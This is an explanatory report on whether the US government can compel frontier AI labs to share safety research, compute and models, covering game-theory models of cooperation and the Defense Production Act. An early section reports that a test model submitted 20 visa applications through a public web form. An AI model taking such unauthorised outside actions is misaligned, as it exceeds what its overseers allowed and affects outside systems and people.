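# Can governments compel AI labs to cooperate on safety research, compute and models?

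## What would it mean to compel AI labs to cooperate?

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and capital, and each keeps secret most of what it learns about building its systems. Compelling them to cooperate would mean that a government orders them to work together or share, makes doing so a condition of something they need, or secures it with a credible threat. The cooperation could cover AI safety research, their computing power, or the models themselves.

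The idea became more politically realistic in September 2026, when the heads of several rival companies said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of the companies could in theory slow its own work at any time. However, the industry's proposals depend on competitors acting together and, to some extent, on regulation.

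### The labs and their research

These companies are known as frontier labs. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, describes frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large datasets and then used for many applications. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong on any list of the labs, but lists differ on the others. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted five major American labs in May 2026, including Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta is not among the five, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists it as a signatory of a White House safety accord.

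A government that wanted to bind the frontier labs would have to define in the rule which companies it covers. One US Senate bill, S. 5601, does this with dollar thresholds. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI, if they also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did.

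Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aim to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. A lead in building such systems is worth a great deal to investors and others. Huamani and Chan report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for stock-market listings of potentially record size (OpenAI has put its own off past 2026), and that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. A lab that gives something useful to a competitor gives up part of the lead its owners are paying for.

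Safety research is the work of finding, measuring and preventing harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Anthropic disclosed an example of such behaviour in October 2026. The company told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Researchers want to know how often a model does this, what in its training led to it, and how to catch it before the model can reach outside systems.

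*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways labs could work together. They could run joint tests, report incidents and near misses to one another, exchange methods, and jointly build models used only for testing. Labs already do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six large members, has an arrangement for sharing information.

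A government would struggle to do the research itself, even if it might prefer to. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the labs that build them. Hatheway sees this as a reason to distrust a safety regime that relies on insiders. It also explains why a state that wants the work done soon has to get it from the labs.

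### Findings, compute and models

If a lab develops a test that detects whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, it can share the test with five competitors and still use it exactly as before. Economists call such a good non-rival. The lab may still lose some of its advantage by sharing, because its competitors save the cost of developing the test themselves, and some safety findings also help make models more capable.

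Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model, is different because an hour on a given chip can go to only one job. If a lab has to lend a tenth of its chips to a joint safety project, it has a tenth fewer for its own work, however the rule is drafted. But the loan is easy to measure, and the lab gets its chips back when the project ends, though they will be somewhat older. Felstead mentions pooling compute to support smaller labs and to keep safety tests from losing out when resources are short, but he means a voluntary pool.

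Compelled sharing is most awkward for models. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, fit into files that anyone with enough storage can copy. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. As with a research finding, the owner can still use the model after sharing it. But the recipient gets the product of the entire training run, and no later order can ensure that a competitor has deleted every copy.

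It therefore matters what a proposal means by "model access". A competitor might send queries, as any customer can, get a version with fewer safeguards, or hold the weights. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that the three companies are to give government testers models with safeguards reduced or disabled. Even queries carry some risk, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers and acquire some of the original's abilities, which is called distillation. Members of Congress worry about foreign companies doing this. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill under which the federal standards institute would work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them.

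What an order could achieve depends on whether it covers research, compute or models. An official can check whether a lab has supplied a stated number of chip-hours. It is much harder to check whether the lab has shared all its findings, because only the lab knows what it has found. A reluctant lab can also write up its results so that nobody learns much from them. Handing over a model is easy to verify but almost impossible to reverse. A single legal instrument probably wouldn't suit all three.

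### How hard a government can push

The strongest tool is a direct order with a penalty for disobedience. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, in October 2026. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

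A condition leaves a lab more choice than an order does. The state offers something the lab wants, such as a contract or a licence, and attaches terms. S. 5601 proposes conditions of this kind for Pentagon contracts. A covered supplier would have to report on its security with any bid, recertify the information at least every 90 days, and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that poses an acute national-security risk. A company that disliked these terms could stop selling to the Pentagon. But if a lab needed a licence to train or sell models at all, it could hardly refuse the conditions attached, and they would in effect be orders.

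A government can pressure labs by threatening to regulate them, even without a law in place. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, examine their models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements with it. Tom's Hardware describes the arrangements as voluntary, but notes that they came one day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review. It is unclear whether the reports influenced the companies, since such agreements presumably take longer than a day to negotiate, but the companies knew they were dealing with a government that might use compulsion.

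With a subsidy, the government pays part of the cost of joint work, for instance by giving free computing time to labs that test together. A lab that declines is no worse off than before, unless its competitors gain an advantage by accepting.

The mildest measure is to remove a legal obstacle. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep it from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach an exemption to that year's defence legislation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information on loss of control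 over AI systems and on cyber or biological threats, among other things. The bill would not require them to share it. The need for the exemption is contested. In the same article, OpenAI's policy chief said that his company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and did not need a waiver, while the FTC's chair said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one.

### Where cooperation stops being voluntary

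A workable test of compulsion is whether the government makes a lab that refuses worse off than it would have been had the government stayed out. A fine, the loss of a licence or a believable prospect of harsher rules would count, but an official recommendation alone would not, however warm. The more the lab needs what it stands to lose, the less its agreement shows that it was willing. By this test, subsidies and antitrust exemptions leave cooperation voluntary, direct orders compel it, and conditions and threats can do either.

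Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests that withholding a government contract can harm a company, even though no company is entitled to one. In contract negotiations, Anthropic asked to exclude two uses of its models, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. As Harris and Cho recount, President Trump directed federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and lifted them after 18 days, though it is less certain that these controls were part of the same dispute. The contract dispute made other contractors cautious about dealing with the company.

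Still, Anthropic did not give in. One court permanently blocked a key designation, an appeals court upheld another, and public use of the company's Claude models surged. The dispute was about what the state may do with a model, not about sharing among competitors. But it indicates that a contract condition can have considerable force beyond the contract itself, and that a rich company with access to the courts can withstand much of that force.

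An agreement's official label is a poor guide to whether it compels labs to cooperate. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making it binding regulation. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates for specific measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

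Incident reporting is the opposite case. In October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's task force on AI, declared that disclosing and remedying security incidents was a national-security obligation, not a voluntary step, but Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting a few days later, although its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. The pressure on companies to follow both the accord and the reporting obligation probably comes mostly from what they expect the government to do next.

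### Duties to the government and duties between rivals

The reporting obligation requires a lab to give information to the government, but the lab need not share it with competitors. Most of what Washington has demanded or debated takes this form. In 2024 the Biden administration required safety-test reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems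 that help to build their successors.

A duty between rivals would require a lab to give something to its competitors or to act in step with them. The clearest AI example is a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead describes. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers are notified and also stop work on similar models. Work resumes only after an investigation and once certain safety thresholds are reached. Labs could follow the scheme under public pressure alone, sign a contract, or each engage the same auditor. In a fourth version, the law requires the pause, and this is the only version in which the government compels anything. A lab would then have to let competitors learn of a failed test, which it would be very reluctant to do, and the competitors would have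 to halt projects of their own in response.

A duty to share models with the government poses much less commercial risk to a lab than a duty to share them with competitors. CAISI does not sell AI models, so a lab that lends it one with the safeguards off loses little as long as the office keeps the model secure. The lab could lose its lead if it made the same loan to a competitor. The government's success in obtaining early access is therefore weak evidence that it could get labs to open their models to one another.

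A duty to report to the government could also lead labs to share information with each other. If officials passed one lab's incident reports on to the others, the labs would be sharing through the state, which might be the whole purpose of reporting a newly discovered attack. Barnett and Scher discuss a more drastic possibility, a national project in which the US government itself races to build advanced AI and perhaps brings in the existing developers. Labs inside such a project would have few secrets from one another.

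The government has also begun to influence whom the labs supply. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Choosing among a lab's customers is different from requiring it to serve a competitor, but the power involved is similar.

At the federal level in the United States, the position in early December 2026 was roughly this:

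| | Duty to the government | Duty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Research findings** | In part: incident reports, with no stated penalty; FTC demands to two labs | None known; some sharing by choice |
| **Compute** | None known | None known; voluntary pooling suggested |
| **Models** | Mostly by agreement: five labs give access before release | None known; limited cross-testing by choice |

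## Why do rival labs share less than would benefit them all?

Every frontier lab could gain if all shared their safety findings, yet each could have good reason to withhold its own. A small game with invented numbers shows how this happens and how large a penalty a government order would need to carry to change it.

### Two labs and one decision

Suppose two labs each decide whether to disclose their safety findings to the other. Receiving the other's findings is worth 5, because they save work and prevent costly failures. Disclosing costs 3 in lost advantage. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell:

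| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **Lab A withholds** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −3 by sharing and 0 by withholding. A does better by 3 if it withholds, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get 0, although they would have had 2 each if both had shared. A lab is free riding if it gets the 5 without contributing or, less openly, if it sends in thin reports.

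Because the labs in this game are equals, an order binding both would move each from 0 to 2, and they might welcome it. But suppose A is so far ahead that B's findings are worth only 1 to it. Mutual sharing then leaves A with −2, so A would rather nobody shared. Compelled sharing helps a clear leader's competitor and leaves the leader worse off, so the leader will probably fight the order.

### When the labs meet again

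Labs make this decision repeatedly, so each can punish the other for withholding. Suppose each lab shares until the other withholds once, and then never shares again. Let δ be the weight a lab puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If both labs always share, each gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A lab that withholds gets 5 once and 0 afterwards. Neither lab therefore gains by withholding if δ is at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6.

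A lab with a weight of 0.9 passes easily. But suppose the race has a 40 percent chance of ending each round, perhaps because one lab pulls decisively ahead. The next round then happens only 60 percent of the time, so the effective weight is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is too low for the lab to keep sharing. It would keep sharing only if the chance of the race ending were at most a third per round.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, similarly argue that if AI advances very rapidly, development looks more like a single game than a repeated one. But they think single-round games generally make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. Price-fixing cartels also depend on repeated dealings, and some have lasted for years.

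To retaliate, a lab must also notice that the other has cheated. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheating lab collects 5 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.6, which requires a weight of at least about 0.77. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same problem in a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low and keep pace with safety when it is high. In between, either outcome can be stable.

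They then assume that each firm sees the other's progress only when it deploys a model. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its competitor can respond. The assumption is realistic, since labs often have models in house that are more capable than the ones they sell.

### Adding an order

If a government orders both labs to share, a lab that withholds has probability p of being caught and receiving a penalty F. Withholding was worth 3 more than sharing whatever the other lab did, so sharing becomes each lab's best choice when pF exceeds 3, even if it expects the other lab to disobey.

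The penalty F has to be above 3.3 if officials catch nine violations in ten, and above 30 if they catch one in ten. If one unit of payoff is worth $100 million, these thresholds are about $333 million and $3 billion.

Orders work best on what officials can observe. Officials could check whether a lab had supplied chip-hours more easily than whether it had disclosed "all relevant safety findings". A good drafter would replace that vague duty with a checkable one, such as running a given test on every new model and sending the method and results to the other labs. However, a lab could comply in full and still withhold a discovery that the drafter had not anticipated.

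Mistakes by officials make the penalty less effective. If q is the probability that they penalise a lab that did share, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 3. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.05, F has to exceed 60. This is likely to be a problem for research, since a lab accused of hiding its findings may not have any.

A much weaker order can be enough when the labs already deal with each other repeatedly. At the effective weight of 0.54, where sharing just failed, sharing can survive if a lab that withholds also risks a penalty in every round and pF is at least 0.3, a tenth of what a single round requires. The penalty can be this small because it only has to offset the part of the gain from withholding that the threat of retaliation doesn't. However, the labs still have to notice each other's cheating. Mutual withholding also remains stable, because a penalty this small won't persuade a lab to share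 if it expects the other to withhold.

### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analyse responsible AI development in general as a game of this form. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact, and it can go on competing in everything else. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

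- High trust means that each lab thinks the other is likely to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other some evidence of this when they tested each other's public models in 2025.
- Shared upside is the value of mutual cooperation, which is 2 in the game. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies jointly create datasets for safety research, which each would otherwise have to build or do without.
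- Low exposure means losing little if the other lab doesn't reciprocate, so that the −3 is closer to zero. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and gave a small number of research partners access to it, without opening it to everyone.
- Low advantage means gaining little by withholding when the other lab shares, so that the 5 is smaller. A government could lower it by reserving early access to the newest chips for labs that cooperate.
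- Shared downside is how bad things get when nobody cooperates, which is 0 in the game and could be much worse. The FTC sent its demands about safety incidents to Anthropic and OpenAI alike, and a serious accident at one lab could bring harsh rules for all of them.

In the worked game, trust alone does not lead a lab to share. Sharing lowers a lab's payoff by 3 whatever the other does, so a lab would withhold even if it were certain that the other would share. Trust starts to matter when a lab gains less from exploiting the other than from mutual sharing. Suppose the payoff from exploiting the other lab fell from 5 to 1 because customers left a lab that they knew was withholding. A lab would then share if it put the chance of the other sharing above 75 percent, and a government could help just by letting each lab see what the other was doing. Unless payoffs change in this way, meetings and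 pledges that build goodwill are unlikely to achieve much.

### What labs learn about each other in a race

The sharing game leaves out how hard each lab chooses to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

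A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each sets s at μ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability x sets s at x/(en − e + 1). If all capabilities are public, the leader sets s at its lead over the second team divided by e. (Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases.) For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

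| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information. A leader that knows its competitor is close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing has to choose for the average case. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With μ = 2, e = 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 percent.

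A government today cannot choose the left-hand column, because labs already know a good deal about their own abilities and anyone can compare the models they release. This is therefore a weaker argument against compelled disclosure than it first appears. The choice is between the other two columns, and which is safer depends on enmity. Publicity is more dangerous in the first row and safer in the second.

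The information in the model is also only about who is ahead. A technique for catching an AI system that deceives its testers reveals little about that, while an unreleased system's score on a hacking test reveals a lot. A government could order labs to share their methods with one another but their scores only with the government. The model also leaves out the main benefit of sharing safety research, which is that discoveries can reduce how much precautions slow labs down. It assumes that a precaution always slows a lab by the same amount.

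Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information, since hidden capabilities make restraint harder in their model. The results differ because their firms can respond to each other over time, while the teams in the 2013 model choose once. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Knowing a competitor's position gives a lab a reason to cut corners when there is no agreement, but helps it check for cheating when there is one. So compelling labs to disclose their capabilities looks safer when there is also some agreed limit on speed.

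*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what would happen if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. In the model, no lab could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that real publication comes with delays, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign competitors read what is published. The model also leaves out any separate cost of contributing and labs' revenue from customers, so it is of little use for explaining free riding. A leading lab would presumably resist an order to publish everything more than any other order, because it works by taking away the lab's lead.

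If labs shared only their safety findings, they would still be racing, and they might use some of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, a figure taken from a scenario and not an estimate. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut this to 63 percent if the labs kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, the probability falls only to 66 percent, though most of the benefit remains.

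Fudenberg and Koh are somewhat more encouraging. In their model, faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, though labs may still race. Racing may also reduce the amount of safety research available to share. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing shifts people from safety research to capabilities and leaves less time to study models at each level of capability.

### Does cooperation produce more research?

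The discussion so far has assumed that the findings already exist and the labs only decide whether to share them. But a lab that expects to hand over its results may do less research. The standard analysis of this problem is *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In its model, two firms sell the same product and do research that lowers their production costs. The spillover β is the fraction of one firm's cost reduction that its competitor gets for free.

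Each firm first sets its research and then its output. A firm's output rises with (2 − β) times its own research plus (2β − 1) times its competitor's. When β is above one half, the second term is positive, so a firm's research helps its competitor on balance. The cost reduction the competitor gets for free outweighs the harm of facing a stronger opponent. A firm deciding alone ignores this benefit and does too little research. Firms that set their research budgets jointly, while still competing for sales, take the benefit into account and do more. When β is below one half, research hurts the competitor on balance, and firms that decide jointly do less of it.

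The size of the effect depends on the slope of the demand curve, b, and on γ, which measures how quickly extra research gets more expensive. With bγ = 2, deciding jointly raises each firm's research by 78 percent when β is 0.8 and lowers it by 40 percent when β is 0.2.

An order to disclose raises β but, unlike joint budget-setting, leaves each firm to choose its own research budget. In the same example, raising β from 0.2 to 0.8 makes each firm cut its research by a third. Each firm also gets more from the other's research, which exactly offsets the cut, so production costs don't change. At complete disclosure (β = 1), the cost reduction is about a tenth smaller than at β = 0.2.

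*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) finds that a joint venture whose members still compete in their research decisions produces less technological improvement than firms working independently. It ranks ventures whose members make those decisions jointly much higher. A government that compels labs to share findings may therefore also have to make them fund the research, and the money and staff they commit are fairly easy to count.

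Spillovers from AI safety research are probably above one half for some projects and below it for others. In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect larger spillovers from generic research than from specific, applied development, and the largest from integrated laboratories where communication is perfect. By that reasoning, a general method for testing dangerous capabilities is a better candidate for joint work than a fix that depends on one lab's training process.

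The analysis is "very partial", as its authors say, and fits AI safety only loosely. It assumes two firms, a linear demand curve, and research that only cuts costs. Safety research may instead raise a lab's costs while making an industry-wide disaster less likely. Firms in the model must also choose between joint and separate research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* drops that assumption and finds that firms do both, with joint research making up 20 to 80 percent of the total and a larger share when spillovers are higher. The two kinds of research reinforce each other, so a modest joint programme needn't displace what labs do on their own. Economists have since looked for such effects in real consortia, including the American chipmakers' Sematech.

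### If labs value safety for itself

All these models assume that labs care mainly about their own success. Askell and colleagues don't find this plausible for AI companies, whose employees and investors also care how the products affect people. They use the assumption as a kind of worst case, and warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

Even moderate concern for safety changes the worked example a good deal. Suppose each lab values the other's being safer at 2. Sharing then lowers a lab's own payoff by a net 1 instead of 3, and mutual sharing gives each lab 4. In a single round, an order works only if the expected penalty, pF, exceeds 1, so at a detection rate of one in ten the penalty has to exceed 10 instead of 30. If the game repeats, sharing lasts when labs give future payoffs a weight above (5 − 4)/(5 − 0) = 0.2, so the labs that failed to sustain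 it at 0.54 would now succeed without an order.

But concern for safety can also discourage sharing. A lab may believe it is the only one careful enough to build very powerful AI. In the race model, such a lab has high enmity, because it sees a competitor's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. It might then withhold findings or rush because it believes this is the responsible thing to do.

The cost of 3 is also open to doubt. Askell and colleagues point out that being first isn't always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also note that drug companies gain from speed but don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of failure. Stricter liability for AI accidents might therefore achieve some of what a sharing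 order would, by making other labs' safety findings more valuable and neglect more expensive.

Cooperation is also a matter of degree, and labs can fall short without meaning to or disagree about whether someone has kept a promise. The payoffs will differ from one finding to the next. A lab might warn others about a newly discovered attack without being ordered to, but might accept a heavy fine rather than disclose a result that reveals how it trained its best model.

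## Which powers could the US government use?

The most obvious legal basis for ordering a lab to share its research, compute or models is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 with steel mills and tank factories in mind. The administration can also restrict exports, attach terms to what it buys, and make requests that a company would find awkward to refuse. In 2026 it used or threatened to use all of these powers against frontier labs. Those disputes were about how the government could use a model or who else could have it, and none was about making a lab share with a competitor. Any account of how these powers could make labs cooperate is therefore largely inference.

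### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Only Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act are still in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Rozenshtein points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Title I contains two powers that work quite differently.

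A priority order puts the government ahead of a company's other customers for something the company already sells. A lab under such an order would process the Pentagon's queries to its model before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly in defence procurement, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers it well established.

The powers to compel contracts and allocate resources go much further. The president can require any company he finds capable to accept and perform a contract, and he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on any conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper in this way during the Korean War. During the coronavirus pandemic, both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies and vaccines. Courts have hardly tested these broader powers. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a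 former chief judge of the armed forces' appeals court, who documented that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea.

Title I is the part of the DPA most likely to support a duty between rivals. Its priorities provision covers "contracts or orders" that promote national defence and doesn't require the government to be the buyer, so priority can extend to one company's orders from another. The allocation power fits even better, because allocating a good means choosing among its private users. Officials could once decide which factories got copper, so they can arguably decide which AI projects get chip-hours. No administration appears to have tried this.

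Under section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act, the president can control a material's general distribution in the marketplace only after finding that it is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. A routine priority order to one company does not require these findings, although the Congressional Research Service presents them as a condition on Title I as a whole.

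Advanced AI chips might well meet the test. A safety finding almost certainly would not, since it has no civilian market to disrupt and is scarce only because the lab keeps it secret. To obtain findings, an administration would have to argue that it was not controlling a market, and rely on compelled contracting instead.

Under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president can use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things that national defence requires. Loans can go to nonprofit research corporations and can pay for "the development of technological processes", so the government could probably help fund a joint safety laboratory on the condition that its results are shared. But a lab can turn the money down, and the sums are modest by the labs' standards. Purchases and subsidies totalling more than $50 million for one shortfall generally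 need an act of Congress. By comparison, Senate bill S. 5601 sets the threshold for a large developer at $1 billion of research spending over three years. The Pentagon requested about $30 billion in DPA funding for 2027, but much of it was for chemicals, minerals and missiles.

Title VII also lets the government gather information, and President Biden relied on this power in his 2023 executive order on AI. The order required labs to report to the government, but not to one another, on their training runs, their model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Biden's successor has since rescinded the order.

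The government might still be able to pass such information on. Section 705 of the act protects what a company submits in confidence, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. An administration could in principle collect safety findings from each lab, make that determination, and give the others what it thought they needed. In practice, this would oblige rival labs to share their findings with each other. The labs would very likely sue, perhaps claiming compensation for lost trade secrets. The power also covers only information a lab already has, so the government couldn't use it to make two labs do an experiment together.

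Two other parts of Title VII depend on people agreeing to take part. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors under section 708, which carry a limited antitrust defence, and can set up a pool of industry executives willing to serve in government.

The original DPA also let the president requisition property for national defence, in return for payment. That would have been the most direct way to obtain a lab's chips or files, but Congress let the power lapse in 1953. Today the act lets the government direct how a company uses its property but not take it over.

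### What exactly is the demand?

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, which required it to drop its two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. Biden had earlier used the act to make AI labs report to the government, which makes it harder for a lab to claim that the DPA doesn't apply to AI at all, but an order to supply a product demands much more than a reporting duty.

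Rozenshtein argues that nobody can say whether the DPA permits such an order without knowing exactly what the government is demanding. In his analysis, the answer depends on whether the act can make a company supply something it doesn't currently make, and on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one.

Federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have answered yes to the first question. Baker disagrees because he thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly and did not. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous laws. The Supreme Court used this principle, called the major questions doctrine, to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. The Commerce Department's regulations also allow a company to refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department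 directs otherwise.

The second question has no single answer even in Anthropic's case. Suppose the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this was the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government, but that neither side's argument is decisive.

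If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, the result would look much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, but Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this. He compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A New York magistrate judge refused one of those attempts, though the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free-speech question, because a company's choices in training a model might count as editorial choices.

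Rozenshtein doesn't discuss sharing among competitors, but his two questions suggest a rough ranking of the demands a government might make:

| Demand on a lab | Does the lab already supply it? | Likely footing under Title I |
|---|---|---|
| Let a competitor send queries on normal terms | Yes | Fairly good |
| Let a competitor send queries without the usual restrictions | Disputed, as with Claude | Uncertain |
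| Supply computing time to a joint project | Only if it rents out compute | Fairly good if so, otherwise weak |
| Hand over a model's weights | Usually not | Weak |
| Disclose unpublished safety findings | No | Weak |
| Do new research with competitors | No | Very weak |

The Defense Production Act (DPA) therefore seems poorly suited to compelling joint safety research. Of the demands the government could make, joint research has the weakest legal basis. The demand with the strongest basis, letting one lab query another's model, would add little because labs can often query their competitors' public models already.

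Because the DPA carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects that a lab would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. Complying first is tolerable when the order is to supply the Pentagon, but it is a poor option when the order is to give a competitor the model weights, because winning the case later would not make the weights secret again. A judge would therefore have an unusually good reason to suspend that kind of order at once.

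### The Pentagon and Anthropic in court

When Anthropic refused to give way, the administration turned to procurement law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had been the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks. Hegseth announced the company's designation as a risk, then issued his formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The determination used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers risks in the technology the government buys. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. It also designated the company a risk under a second, narrower statute.

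Rozenshtein had already noticed that the government's position was awkward. It would have to claim that Anthropic's technology was essential to national defence to justify a DPA order, but it had to claim that the same technology endangered national defence to justify a designation.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, a federal judge in California threw out the designation made under the narrower statute, because that law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced its contract. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

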